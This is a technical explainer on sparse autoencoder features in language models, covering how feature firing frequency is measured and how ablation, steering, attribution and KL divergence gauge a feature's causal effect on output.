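# Activation frequency and causal influence of sparse features in language models

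## Sparse features and how their firing is counted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each dictionary entry is called a feature. Researchers count how often, and how strongly, a feature switches on while the model processes text. They also change features and record what happens to the model's output. Counting takes less computation, because one pass over a corpus covers every feature, while measuring effects on output takes a separate intervention for each one. Counts could therefore be a useful substitute for interventions if features that are on often or strongly also have large effects on what the model writes. Most of the evidence on how far this holds comes from open models of up to about 9 billion parameters, and some of it comes from 2026 preprints by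 small teams.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. In Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers, the vector has 2,304 entries. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, giving token $t$ with logit $\ell_t$ the probability $e^{\ell_t}/\sum_v e^{\ell_v}$, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model draws the next token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process, so a feature can affect the text only by changing these probabilities.

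### The autoencoder and its loss

Single neurons are poor units for interpreting a model's activity because many respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) assume that activations are linear combinations of vectors that correspond to individual features, and that only a few features are active on any input (*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, 2023). If both assumptions hold, a model can represent many more features than its activation vector has entries (superposition), and a sufficiently large dictionary might separate them. In an early demonstration, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features.

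Write $x$ for the residual stream at one token and $m$ for the number of features. The encoder computes an activation for each feature, and the decoder uses those activations to rebuild $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction of feature $i$, which detects the feature. The vector $d_i$ is its decoder direction, which is added to the sum when the feature is on. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, so most activations are zero. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) explains that the activation $f_i(x)$ measures how much of a feature is in use on an input, while the decoder direction specifies what the feature represents.

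Training adjusts both sets of directions to minimize a loss, averaged over a large number of tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes total activation. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations on each token, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of tokens, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The average number of features that fire on a token is called L0.

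Neither term of the loss contains a logit or a next-token probability, so nothing in training ties a feature's firing to its effect on the output. The dictionary will include a direction that is large and common in the residual stream even if later layers don't use it, and may omit a small one on which the output depends heavily. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that there is only indirect reason to believe the directions in such a dictionary matter to the network.

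They also tried an alternative loss on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. It keeps the sparsity penalty but replaces reconstruction with KL divergence, a measure of how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the SAE's output replaces the original activity. At layer 6, for the same harm to the model's predictions, an SAE trained with the usual loss needed about 69 features per token, and one trained with the new loss needed about 28. Part of that reduction might come from a shortcut, since the new SAE changed the normal activity of later layers. A version also trained to match the later layers needed about 37. Much of the ordinary SAE's firing therefore seems to have described activity that next-token prediction did not require, at least in this one small model.

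### Measures of firing

A feature fires on a token when its activation there is above zero, and its firing frequency is the share of tokens in a specified dataset on which it fires. For example, in a hypothetical corpus of a million tokens, split into 10,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, a feature for sailing terms fires 300 times, all in 20 prompts about boats. Its activations add up to 1,200, and the largest is 22.

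| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | firings ÷ all tokens | 300 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.03% |
| Frequency per prompt | prompts with at least one firing ÷ all prompts | 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.2% |
| Mean strength when firing | summed activation ÷ firings | 1,200 ÷ 300 = 4 |
| Mean strength over all tokens | summed activation ÷ all tokens | 1,200 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0012 |
| Maximum strength | largest single activation | 22 |

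These measures can rank features differently. If the same 300 firings had each occurred in a different prompt, the firing frequency would still be 0.03%, but the frequency per prompt would be 3%, fifteen times higher. The two means differ by a factor of more than 3,000, so a reported "mean activation" is hard to interpret unless the paper names the denominator. Because the firings are clustered, a random sample of 100 of these prompts would miss the sailing feature about four times in five.

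Zhang and Wang prefer a relative measure. They divide a feature's activation on an input by the sum of all feature activations on that input, then average the result over inputs. Across hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently firing features accounted for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs. If activation were split evenly among 4,000 features, ten of them would account for 0.25%. The features with the largest shares were also less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. The paper's abstract describes these features as "contributing most to model computation", but the measure can't support that claim because it only describes firing. Elsewhere, Zhang and Wang acknowledge that a feature's causal role depends on whether and how later layers use it.

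To find features related to a particular behavior, comparing their frequency on relevant and neutral text is more useful than looking at raw frequency. A feature for commas may fire on 5% of tokens in any text, while a feature for requests to break the law may fire on 2% of tokens in a set of harmful prompts and 0.03% in ordinary prose. Subtracting the frequency on neutral text leaves the comma feature near zero and the lawbreaking feature near 2%. In the workshop paper *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) did this with prompts on safety-relevant topics. They ranked features by a score based on the difference in frequency, kept the top 300 from dictionaries of 16,384 to 131,072 features, and then tested each one's effect on the output separately. Many features never fired on their reference set of 99 prompts, but failing to fire on such a small sample is weak evidence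 that a feature is rare.

In a BatchTopK SAE, whether a feature's activation is above zero on a token depends on which other tokens share the batch, so the same sentence can yield different counts on different runs. *MetaSAEs* (2026) avoids this by using 5 million tokens to set a threshold for each feature that matches its usual firing rate, then counting over 35 million tokens with those thresholds fixed.

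### What moves the count

The dataset is the most obvious influence on a feature's measured frequency. A feature for Danish almost never fires on English web pages but fires very often on a Danish newspaper. Neither figure is the true one, because a frequency is only meaningful for the text it was measured on.

The dictionary's width and sparsity setting determine the average firing frequency. The frequencies of all features add up to L0, so the average is L0 divided by the number of features. With 16,384 features and an L0 of 59, the average is 0.36%. Quadrupling the width at the same L0 lowers the average to 0.09%, even with the same model and text. "Rare" and "common" therefore need a cut-off for each SAE. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for generating text that activates chosen features, counts a feature as low-frequency below 0.1% and high-frequency above 0.5% in Gemma Scope, a public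 collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. For the larger dictionaries of Llama Scope, the counterpart for Llama models, its cut-offs are 0.012% and 0.061%. The sailing feature, at 0.03%, would be low-frequency in the first collection and between the two cut-offs in the second. The benchmark also excludes features above 2% or below 0.001%, because features that are nearly always on or off are hard to interpret.

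Dictionary width also affects how often features fire through feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger or sparser dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, where one feature fires on tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that begin with a capital "L". Each fires less often than a single "starts with L" feature would, even though tokens that start with L are just as common. Braun and colleagues point out that a large enough dictionary could give every data point its own entry.

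Splitting is fairly harmless as long as one can find the pieces and add them up. Feature absorption, named by Chanin and colleagues, is worse. It arises when one concept implies another, as the word "short" implies "starts with S". An SAE could represent the token "short" by firing both features. But if it adds the "starts with S" direction to the decoder direction of "short", it can leave the general feature off and reconstruct the activation equally well. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one fewer feature fires.

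The first demonstration of this used a toy model with four true features. A parent feature was present on 25% of inputs, and a child feature that appeared only with the parent was present on 5%. The SAE learned a parent feature that fired when the parent appeared without the child, on 20% of inputs (25% minus 5%), and the child's decoder direction became the sum of the parent and child directions. When the four true features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly.

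The same thing happens in Gemma-2-2B. In one layer-3 SAE, feature 6510 looks like a decent detector of tokens that start with "S", with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on the token "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. When each active feature was set to zero in turn, 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. That effect disappeared once the "starts with S" component was removed from 1085's direction. So the count for feature 6510 understates how often the concept is present, and some of the concept's influence on the output comes through a feature that, judging by when it fires, seems to represent something else.

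Absorption turned up in all of the hundreds of SAEs tested, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The absorption metric probably undercounts, since it misses cases where several features share the absorbed direction or where the general feature fires weakly. It also stops working past layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to a different token position.

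### From strong examples to a label

After training, a feature is identified only by its number in a list. To name it, researchers collect the passages on which it fires most strongly and ask a person, or now usually a language model, what they have in common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical version of this method, giving GPT-4o-mini up to 15 top-activating sequences per feature and asking for a short description. A second copy of the model was given the description and 100 new sequences, half of which activated the feature at varying strengths, and asked to predict which ones did. The label's score is the share of correct predictions.

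A feature's strongest activations may not resemble its weaker ones. Anthropic's work on its Claude 3 Sonnet model made one feature famous as the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of reading notes on that work, objects that most of the time the feature activates, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits the strongest activations, but a firing count also includes the weak ones, so the two may describe rather different sets of tokens.

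A label's score also depends on the choice of test passages. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random validation sample will probably contain neither, so any label that leads the judge to answer "silent" every time gets a perfect score, and the test doesn't reveal that the feature mixes two concepts. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing half their test passages from those where the feature was known to fire.

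They trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to random starting values. In Gemma-2-2B, the labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. A good score shows that someone can predict when a feature fires, but it seems to be poor evidence that training found a direction the model uses. People who want to change a model's output nevertheless tend to pick features by these same top examples. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) warn in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that a feature's activations are not necessarily the same as its causal effect.

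### Which true features an SAE finds

No one has a list of a real model's true features to check a dictionary against, so Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic data in a preprint that first appeared in February 2026. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding up about 20 of them with random strengths. They then trained SAEs with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, to match the data, and looked for the learned decoder direction nearest to each true one.

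In the more realistic of two versions, the firing probabilities of the true features ranged from about 3 in a million to about 6 in a hundred. All four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance in the data, normally a respectable result, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent ones.

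This is unsurprising given the loss. A feature at the top of that range fires about 20,000 times as often as one at the bottom, so at equal strength, leaving it out adds about 20,000 times as much to the loss. Under the experiment's distribution, the most frequent 9% of features account for roughly three-fifths of all firings. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance while missing nearly all of the features in the tail.

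In the other version, every true feature fired equally often, yet TopK recovered 99.9% of them while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. The design of the SAE evidently matters a lot, as well as frequency, at least on data like these.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to language models. The synthetic features fire independently, unlike real ones. The authors argue that correlations would only make the task harder, and absorption partly supports this. The toy data are also more crowded, with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with 160 in 2,304 for the Gemma SAEs that the same authors studied most closely. This could make the failure look worse than it is in practice. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a larger synthetic benchmark, has a much shorter tail, with base firing probabilities between 0.4 and 0.0005. Still, a bias toward frequent features follows from the loss itself,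 and it would mean that a comparison of rare and common SAE features leaves out most of the model's rare features.

### The same question about single neurons

Researchers asked whether responding to something means mattering to the output well before there were SAEs, and they asked it about neurons in image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared how selective a neuron was with the damage done by removing it. Their selectivity index takes the neuron's mean activity on its favorite class of image, $\mu_{\max}$, and its mean activity on all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

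$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that is active for a single class. To measure importance, the authors fixed a neuron's activity at zero and recorded the change in the network's test loss. (In the convolutional networks they did this to whole feature maps, the sheets of neurons that share one filter.)

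In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from removing it was near zero (0.095), and many highly selective neurons had little effect when removed. In an 11-layer network for the CIFAR-10 image set, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, removing selective feature maps again did no more harm than removing unselective ones. On this evidence, neurons with an obvious meaning were no more likely to be important than other neurons.

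Later results were more mixed but did not restore the old intuition. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) observed in *Selectivity considered harmful* that removing one neuron at a time can mislead when others carry the same information. Experiments that removed many neurons together suggested that selectivity is mildly useful. Leavitt and Morcos then penalized selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), the results showed that networks do not need to learn class selectivity and that learning it can sometimes hurt them. Timing also seems to matter, since *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective neurons does more damage in the first epochs of training than later.

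All of this concerns neurons and image classes. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had not measured selectivity for anything finer than a class, and that their results might not extend to directions that respond to a particular feature, the kind SAEs are meant to find.

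## How the effect of changing a feature is measured

Experiments on SAE features follow the same plan as Morcos and colleagues' neuron-removal experiments, with more variations. The experimenter chooses how to edit the residual stream, at which tokens to edit it, and what quantity to compare before and after. A feature can have a large effect under one set of choices and none under another, so a figure for its causal effect means little unless those choices are stated.

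### Edits along the decoder direction

An intervention adds an edit $\Delta$ to the residual stream $x$. For a single feature $i$, the edit is a multiple of the feature's decoder direction $d_i$, and the common interventions differ only in which multiple they use.

Zero-ablation subtracts the feature's activation times its decoder direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) zero-ablates a set of features at once by subtracting the sum of their contributions. Mean-ablation replaces the activation with its average, $r$, over some reference text. Steering either adds a fixed multiple $s$ of the decoder direction or clamps the feature by holding its activation at a chosen value $c$ for every input. The last two columns below show the distance moved along $d_i$ for the hypothetical sailing feature, which has a mean activation of 0.0012 over all tokens and a maximum of 22.

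| Intervention | Edit $\Delta$ | Token where it fires at 4 | Token where it is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-ablation | $-f_i(x)\,d_i$ | −4 | 0 |
| Mean-ablation, $r = 0.0012$ | $(r - f_i(x))\,d_i$ | −3.9988 | +0.0012 |
| Addition, $s = 22$ | $s\,d_i$ | +22 | +22 |
| Clamping to five times the maximum, $c = 110$ | $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i$ | +106 | +110 |

Both ablations are special cases of clamping, with $c = 0$ and $c = r$. If $d_i$ has length 1, the distance moved equals the edit size. Otherwise, one has to multiply the distance by the length of $d_i$ before comparing features or SAEs.

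Zero-ablation does nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. In the corpus of a million tokens, it would edit only the 300 positions where the feature fires, while clamping would edit all million. An ablation effect averaged over all tokens therefore depends on how often the feature fires, so a rare feature will score low even if each firing has a large effect. Averaging only over the firings, or over the prompts that contain one, avoids this.

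The value that mean-ablation substitutes depends on the text used to compute the mean. The sailing feature averages 0.0012 over the whole corpus but 0.6 over the 20 prompts about boats. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses the average at the same position in the prompt, which makes sense for sentences built from one template. For most sparse features, the choice between zero and the mean hardly matters because they are usually inactive. It matters more for a feature that fires on nearly every token, because zero is an unusual value for that feature, and mean-ablation removes only the variation from one token to the next.

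Clamping values can be relative or absolute. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) express them as multiples of the feature's maximum over the SAE's training data and usually try values between −10 and 10. They typically had to clamp features outside the observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a feature normally fires together with several related ones, and clamping changes only one of them. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use absolute values. They try 20 strengths from 100 to 575 on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and choose the best one for each feature separately.

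Clamping a feature to −5 times its maximum activation is a much stronger intervention than removing the feature. The encoder never outputs a negative activation, so the clamp moves the residual stream to a state that no activation of that feature could produce.

### Which tokens, and why the error stays

Templeton and colleagues steer at every token position of every input, as do Jørgensen and Hansen, who include the marker that opens the sequence. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, steer only at the last position of the prompt but zero-ablate at every position except the first. The choice of positions can decide the result because attention layers carry information forward from earlier tokens. A feature that never fires on the last token may still affect the answer, and ablating it only there would miss that effect.

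Write $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the part of the residual stream that the SAE fails to reproduce. To clamp a feature, one computes the activations, changes one of them, decodes the result into a new reconstruction $\hat{x}'$, and adds $e$ back:

$$x' = \hat{x}' + e, \qquad x' - x = \hat{x}' - \hat{x} = (c - f_i(x))\,d_i$$

Everything except the chosen feature cancels. Without the error term, the change would be $(c - f_i(x))\,d_i - e$, and the measured effect would include the damage from losing $e$, which can be larger than the effect of changing the feature. Suppose the residual stream has length 100 and the SAE misses 10% of its squared length. Then $e$ has length 32, while ablating the sailing feature makes a change of length 4. In practice, the error was 1–15% of the variance in the SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters, and up to 35% in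 those for Claude 3 Sonnet. Marks and colleagues also found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model.

### From the decoder direction to finished text

The measurement that takes the least compute doesn't require running the model. Multiplying the decoder direction by the unembedding matrix, $W_U d_i$, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones the feature would promote if its direction reached the end of the model unchanged. This projection leaves out how later layers process the edit and the final rescaling. It should be more reliable near the end of the model, where fewer layers remain.

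The next readout is the change in a logit on a particular prompt. A single logit is ambiguous, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were. Researchers therefore usually take the difference between two. In the indirect object identification task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and the experimenter subtracts the logit of "John" from the logit of "Mary". This equals the difference in log-probability, since the softmax divides both by the same sum:

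$$\ell_a - \ell_b = \ln p_a - \ln p_b$$

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) prefer the logit difference to accuracy because it can detect a component that consistently helps without changing the model's answer. However, researchers have to choose which two tokens to compare. Templeton and colleagues noticed that, depending on the comparison token, the features with the largest effects could be broadly related to trivia questions or geography.

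KL divergence needs no candidates. With $p$ for the next-token probabilities before the edit and $p'$ for those after it,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_v p_v \ln \frac{p_v}{p'_v}$$

KL divergence is zero if the edit leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the edit takes probability away from tokens that the model had favored. It is never negative, so a feature that promotes the right answer and one that suppresses it can have the same KL divergence.

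A measure closer to the text is whether the most probable token changed. This yes-or-no measure doesn't capture any shift in probabilities that leaves the same token most probable.

The last readout is generated text. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering, the steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a judge model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the target concept, being fluent and following the instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall, whether the answer ignores the concept or repeats its name until the text is ungrammatical. For the instruction rating, the judge is told to consider only whether the answer's topic is related to the instruction, so an answer could presumably score well without doing what the instruction required.

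This readout also takes the most computation. Jørgensen and Hansen generate 20 answers at each of 20 strengths, or 400 answers for every pairing of a feature with a label. To avoid doing this for thousands of features, they first discard most of them using the output score of Arad and colleagues, a proxy for how well a feature steers that takes less computation.

### A shift in probability that never reaches the text

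Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 2.0. The less likely token has a probability of $1/(1+e^{2.0}) = 0.12$. If an edit raises that token's logit by 0.5, the gap falls to 1.5 and its probability rises to $1/(1+e^{1.5}) = 0.18$, an increase of about 50%.

The logit readout shows the full change of 0.5, and the KL divergence is about 0.015. But under greedy decoding, where the model always writes the most probable token, the output token stays the same. If the edit doesn't close the gap at any later step, the whole text is unchanged. The same edit would have changed the text at a point where the gap was only 0.3. So whether a change in logits affects the text under greedy decoding depends on how close the choice already was, as well as on the feature.

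If changing a feature raises the probability of the less likely of two tokens from 12% to 18%, a model that samples its tokens at random will write that token more often. Over ten independent choices with these odds, the chance that it appears at least once rises from 72% to 87%. One different token can lead to a different continuation.

The effect now appears in the text, but detecting it takes many samples. Telling 12% from 18% at the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power takes about 500 samples with the edit and 500 without. Comparing a handful of steered outputs by eye would probably show no difference, or one due to chance.

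The effect also depends on the sampling settings. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.5 before the softmax raises the leading token's probability, and the same edit then moves the weaker token from 0.02 to 0.05. Many systems also cut off improbable tokens. If a system keeps only the smallest set of tokens with a total probability of at least 0.85, it never produces the weaker token before the edit, because the leading token alone has 0.88. After the edit the leading token has 0.82, so the weaker token enters the set and its chance of appearing rises from 0 to 0.18.

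A similar pattern turned up in GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. In the single-author preprint *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small SAE on 2,000 such prompts and found features that fired strongly when a particular name was the right answer. Zero-ablating one of them lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 on prompts where its name was the answer and had essentially no effect on other prompts. The starting difference was about 3.8, so on a typical prompt the odds in favor of the right name fell from roughly 43 to 1 to roughly 22 to 1. Greedy decoding would usually hide this effect, because the right name was still much more likely than the other.

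Munigety then ablated fifteen such features together. The model still preferred the right name on 98% of prompts, and the mean logit difference fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. The paper concludes that the network has redundant routes to the answer, which may be true, but the test doesn't establish it. Each feature mainly affects prompts about its own name, so no single prompt loses fifteen features that support its answer. Removing about 0.7 from a margin of 3.7 would leave most answers unchanged even without redundancy.

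### Estimating the effect from the gradient

Measuring each feature's effect by ablation takes a separate run of the model for every position where the feature fires. On a 100-token prompt, an SAE with an L0 of 59 has about 5,900 such firings across all its features. Attribution estimates all their effects from one gradient.

Let $F(x)$ be the chosen readout, such as a logit difference, as a function of the residual stream. For a small edit, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

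$$F(x + \Delta) - F(x) \approx \nabla F(x) \cdot \Delta$$

The gradient $\nabla F(x)$ lists how fast the readout changes with each entry of the residual stream. Substituting the zero-ablation edit gives the estimated effect of removing feature $i$:

$$\nabla F(x) \cdot (-f_i(x)\,d_i) = -f_i(x)\,\big(d_i \cdot \nabla F(x)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the slope, the change in the readout per unit of the feature's activation. If the sailing feature fires at 4 and the slope is 0.1, removing it should lower the readout by 0.4. Activation strength alone is a poor guide to this effect, since removing a feature that fires at 40 with a slope of 0.001 would lower the readout by only 0.04. Templeton and colleagues report attribution with the sign reversed, so a positive value means the feature supports the chosen token.

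One forward pass computes $F$, and one backward pass computes the gradient at every position. Attribution for each feature then requires only a dot product. Marks and colleagues also use attribution on pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". In this case the edit replaces a feature's activation on one prompt with its activation on the other, which requires a second forward pass.

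Templeton and colleagues had the model complete "John feels" after John says that he wants to be alone. They measured how features affected the logit of "sad" minus the logit of "happy". The two features with the highest attribution were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness, and the same two had the largest effects when ablated. On this prompt and one other, the correlation between attributions and ablation effects was about 0.8. They often used attribution to select a smaller set of features and then ablated those.

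The estimate fails when the slope changes as the feature's value changes. In the two-token example, this happens if the readout is the weaker token's probability. When that probability is 0.12, the slope is $0.12 \times 0.88 \approx 0.105$ per unit of logit.

| Rise in the weaker token's logit | Probability predicted from the slope | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
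| 10 | 1.17 | 0.9997 |

The prediction is good for the small edit, far too low for the middle one, and an impossible value for the largest. Using logits as the readout removes this particular curve, but attention layers contain their own softmax functions, and the model repeatedly rescales its activity. Guo and colleagues found that attribution closely matched the effects of small steering steps but was inaccurate for most features at five times their maximum activation, which is within the range people use for steering.

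A more accurate estimate averages the slope over the whole path from $x$ to $x + \Delta$. Marks and colleagues do this with gradients at ten points, a method called integrated gradients, which takes correspondingly more computation. They needed it mainly for the early layers of Pythia-70M, where the plain estimate was too small. *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its parts. On the Mary-and-John task, its estimates matched the effects of real interventions more closely than plain attribution did, and still took little computation.

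Sudden jumps in activation are harder to predict from a gradient than smooth curves. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) examines predictions of how removing a feature will change the activations in the next layer's TopK SAE. Most removals change which features are in the top $k$. A feature that enters the top $k$ jumps from zero to a sizeable activation, and a gradient computed before the removal doesn't capture this jump. In Pythia-70M, the standard prediction had a median relative error of 0.739, and accounting for the features that enter and leave reduced it to 0.121.

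### Removing a feature and imposing it

Ablation tests whether the model relies on a feature for a given output on a given prompt, while steering tests whether imposing the feature changes the output. The two tests are not interchangeable, because either can show an effect when the other does not.

Ablation and steering can each miss a feature's effect. Suppose two features are redundant, so that a token's logit equals the larger of their activations, and both are at 4. Ablating one leaves the logit at 4 because the other is still active, but steering one to 20 raises the logit to 20. If the token instead needs both features, so that its logit equals the smaller activation, ablating either one lowers the logit from 4 to 0, but steering one to 20 leaves it at 4 because the other feature's activation is still 4.

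Zero-ablating a feature also has no effect when the feature is already inactive. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the bridge, in a conversation where the feature had not been active. Zero-ablating the feature there would have changed nothing. The steering result shows how the direction can affect the model's text, but not what the model had been using to answer.

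Some features have evidence of both kinds. One in the same model fires on functions that perform addition, and it was among the ten features with the highest attribution when the model worked out the result of such code. Clamping it to five times its maximum activation on a function that multiplies led the model to give the product of 1 and 2 as 3. Another feature fires on errors in code. Clamping it to a high positive value made the model produce an error message for correct code, and clamping it to −5 times its maximum made the model predict the output of faulty code as though the bug weren't there. The negative clamp doesn't show that the model relies on the feature, because it set the feature well below zero, the value that would remove it.

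Both kinds of result need a comparison, because a large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, and so will removing enough features. *Decodability is Not Causality* therefore also ablates random sets with the same number of features. This control is useful, but two sets of equal number can still change the activations by very different amounts if one contains strongly firing features and the other doesn't. The direction of an effect matters as well as its size, because removing a feature sometimes improves the model's prediction. In an example that Guo and colleagues selected after their main analysis, zero-ablating one feature in Gemma-2-9B raised the probability of "Turkish" from 0.349 to 0.403 in a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey.

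### An early test of sufficiency and necessity

The 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues was an early proposal for testing whether what an SAE captures is sufficient and necessary for a task. It applied to the whole dictionary rather than to single features. The authors worked on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, at places in the model that earlier research had already tied to the task. Write $a$ for the activity at such a place, $\hat{a}$ for the SAE's reconstruction and $\bar{a}$ for the average activity over the task's prompts:

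$$\text{sufficiency: } a \to \hat{a} \qquad\qquad \text{necessity: } a \to \bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$$

The sufficiency test drops the error term to find out whether the model can still do the task with the reconstruction alone. The necessity test keeps only the error and adds it to the average activity $\bar{a}$. If the reconstruction holds everything the task needs, this should hurt performance as much as replacing the activity with $\bar{a}$ alone. The benchmark is a hand-built dictionary with one direction for each name and each word order. SAEs trained on the task's own prompts did clearly worse than this dictionary on both tests, though not disastrously, and SAEs trained on general web text did worse still.

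They also tested control by trying to turn the activity for one prompt into the activity for another while changing as few features as possible. They recorded the size of each edit as well as the number of features, because anyone can control a model by overwriting all its activity. With the hand-built dictionary, swapping a single direction matched the intended result more than 80% of the time. The task-specific SAEs could change the word order with two to six features but had only a small effect on which name the model gave as its answer. The general SAEs often needed 32 features or more for any detectable control, and did about as well as task-specific SAEs with random decoder directions. These SAEs are old and lightly tuned, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

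Marks and colleagues asked the same two questions about small sets of features in Pythia-70M, on sentences where the verb has to agree with the subject. For a set $C$, they mean-ablated everything outside it and computed the share of performance that remained:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the average readout, $M$ is the whole model and $\emptyset$ is the model with everything mean-ablated. Fewer than 100 components (features and error terms) accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. In the reverse test, mean-ablating only a few of these components eliminated the model's performance on the task. Getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

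## Firing frequency compared with causal effect

Zero-ablation changes nothing on tokens where a feature is silent. If one ablates a feature's firings one at a time, and reads the KL divergence at the token where each occurs, the average effect over a dataset is therefore a product:

$$\text{average effect over all tokens} = \text{firing frequency} \times \text{mean effect per firing}$$

Suppose feature A fires on 20% of tokens, and ablating it where it fires gives a mean KL divergence of 0.001. Feature B fires on 0.01% of tokens, and ablating it where it fires gives a mean of 0.5. In a million tokens, A fires 200,000 times for a total KL divergence of 200, and B fires 100 times for a total of 50. Averaged over all tokens, that is 0.0002 for A and 0.00005 for B. Ablating A therefore has four times the effect on the model's predictions across the whole corpus, even though ablating B has 500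 times the mean effect per firing.

The product is exact only when one firing is ablated at a time and the effect is measured at the same token. Ablating every firing in a prompt at once also changes predictions at tokens where the feature doesn't fire, because attention carries the changes forward.

If a feature's effect per firing were unrelated to how often it fires, its average effect across all tokens would still rise in proportion to its frequency. A positive correlation between frequency and average effect is therefore weak evidence that frequent features have larger effects when they fire.

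### From ablation to steering

Steering by addition makes the same edit at every token, whether or not the feature would have fired there, so the frequency factor drops out. The effect now depends on the size of the edit. For small edits, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit size, because it is zero without an edit and can't be negative, so it starts out flat. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) checked a formula of this kind,

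$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} G\,\Delta,$$

where the matrix $G$ describes how sensitive the next-token probabilities are to each direction at that token. In 303 single-feature ablations at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, the formula ranked the measured KL divergences almost perfectly (rank correlation 0.997).

Suppose feature A usually fires at a strength of 2 and feature B at 10, and both have decoder directions of length 1. Adding 10 units of A's direction changes the activations five times as much as ablating A, so the KL divergence should be about 25 times as large.

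| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency | 20% | 0.01% |
| Mean KL per firing when ablated | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Mean KL over all tokens when ablated | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| Assumed strength when firing | 2 | 10 |
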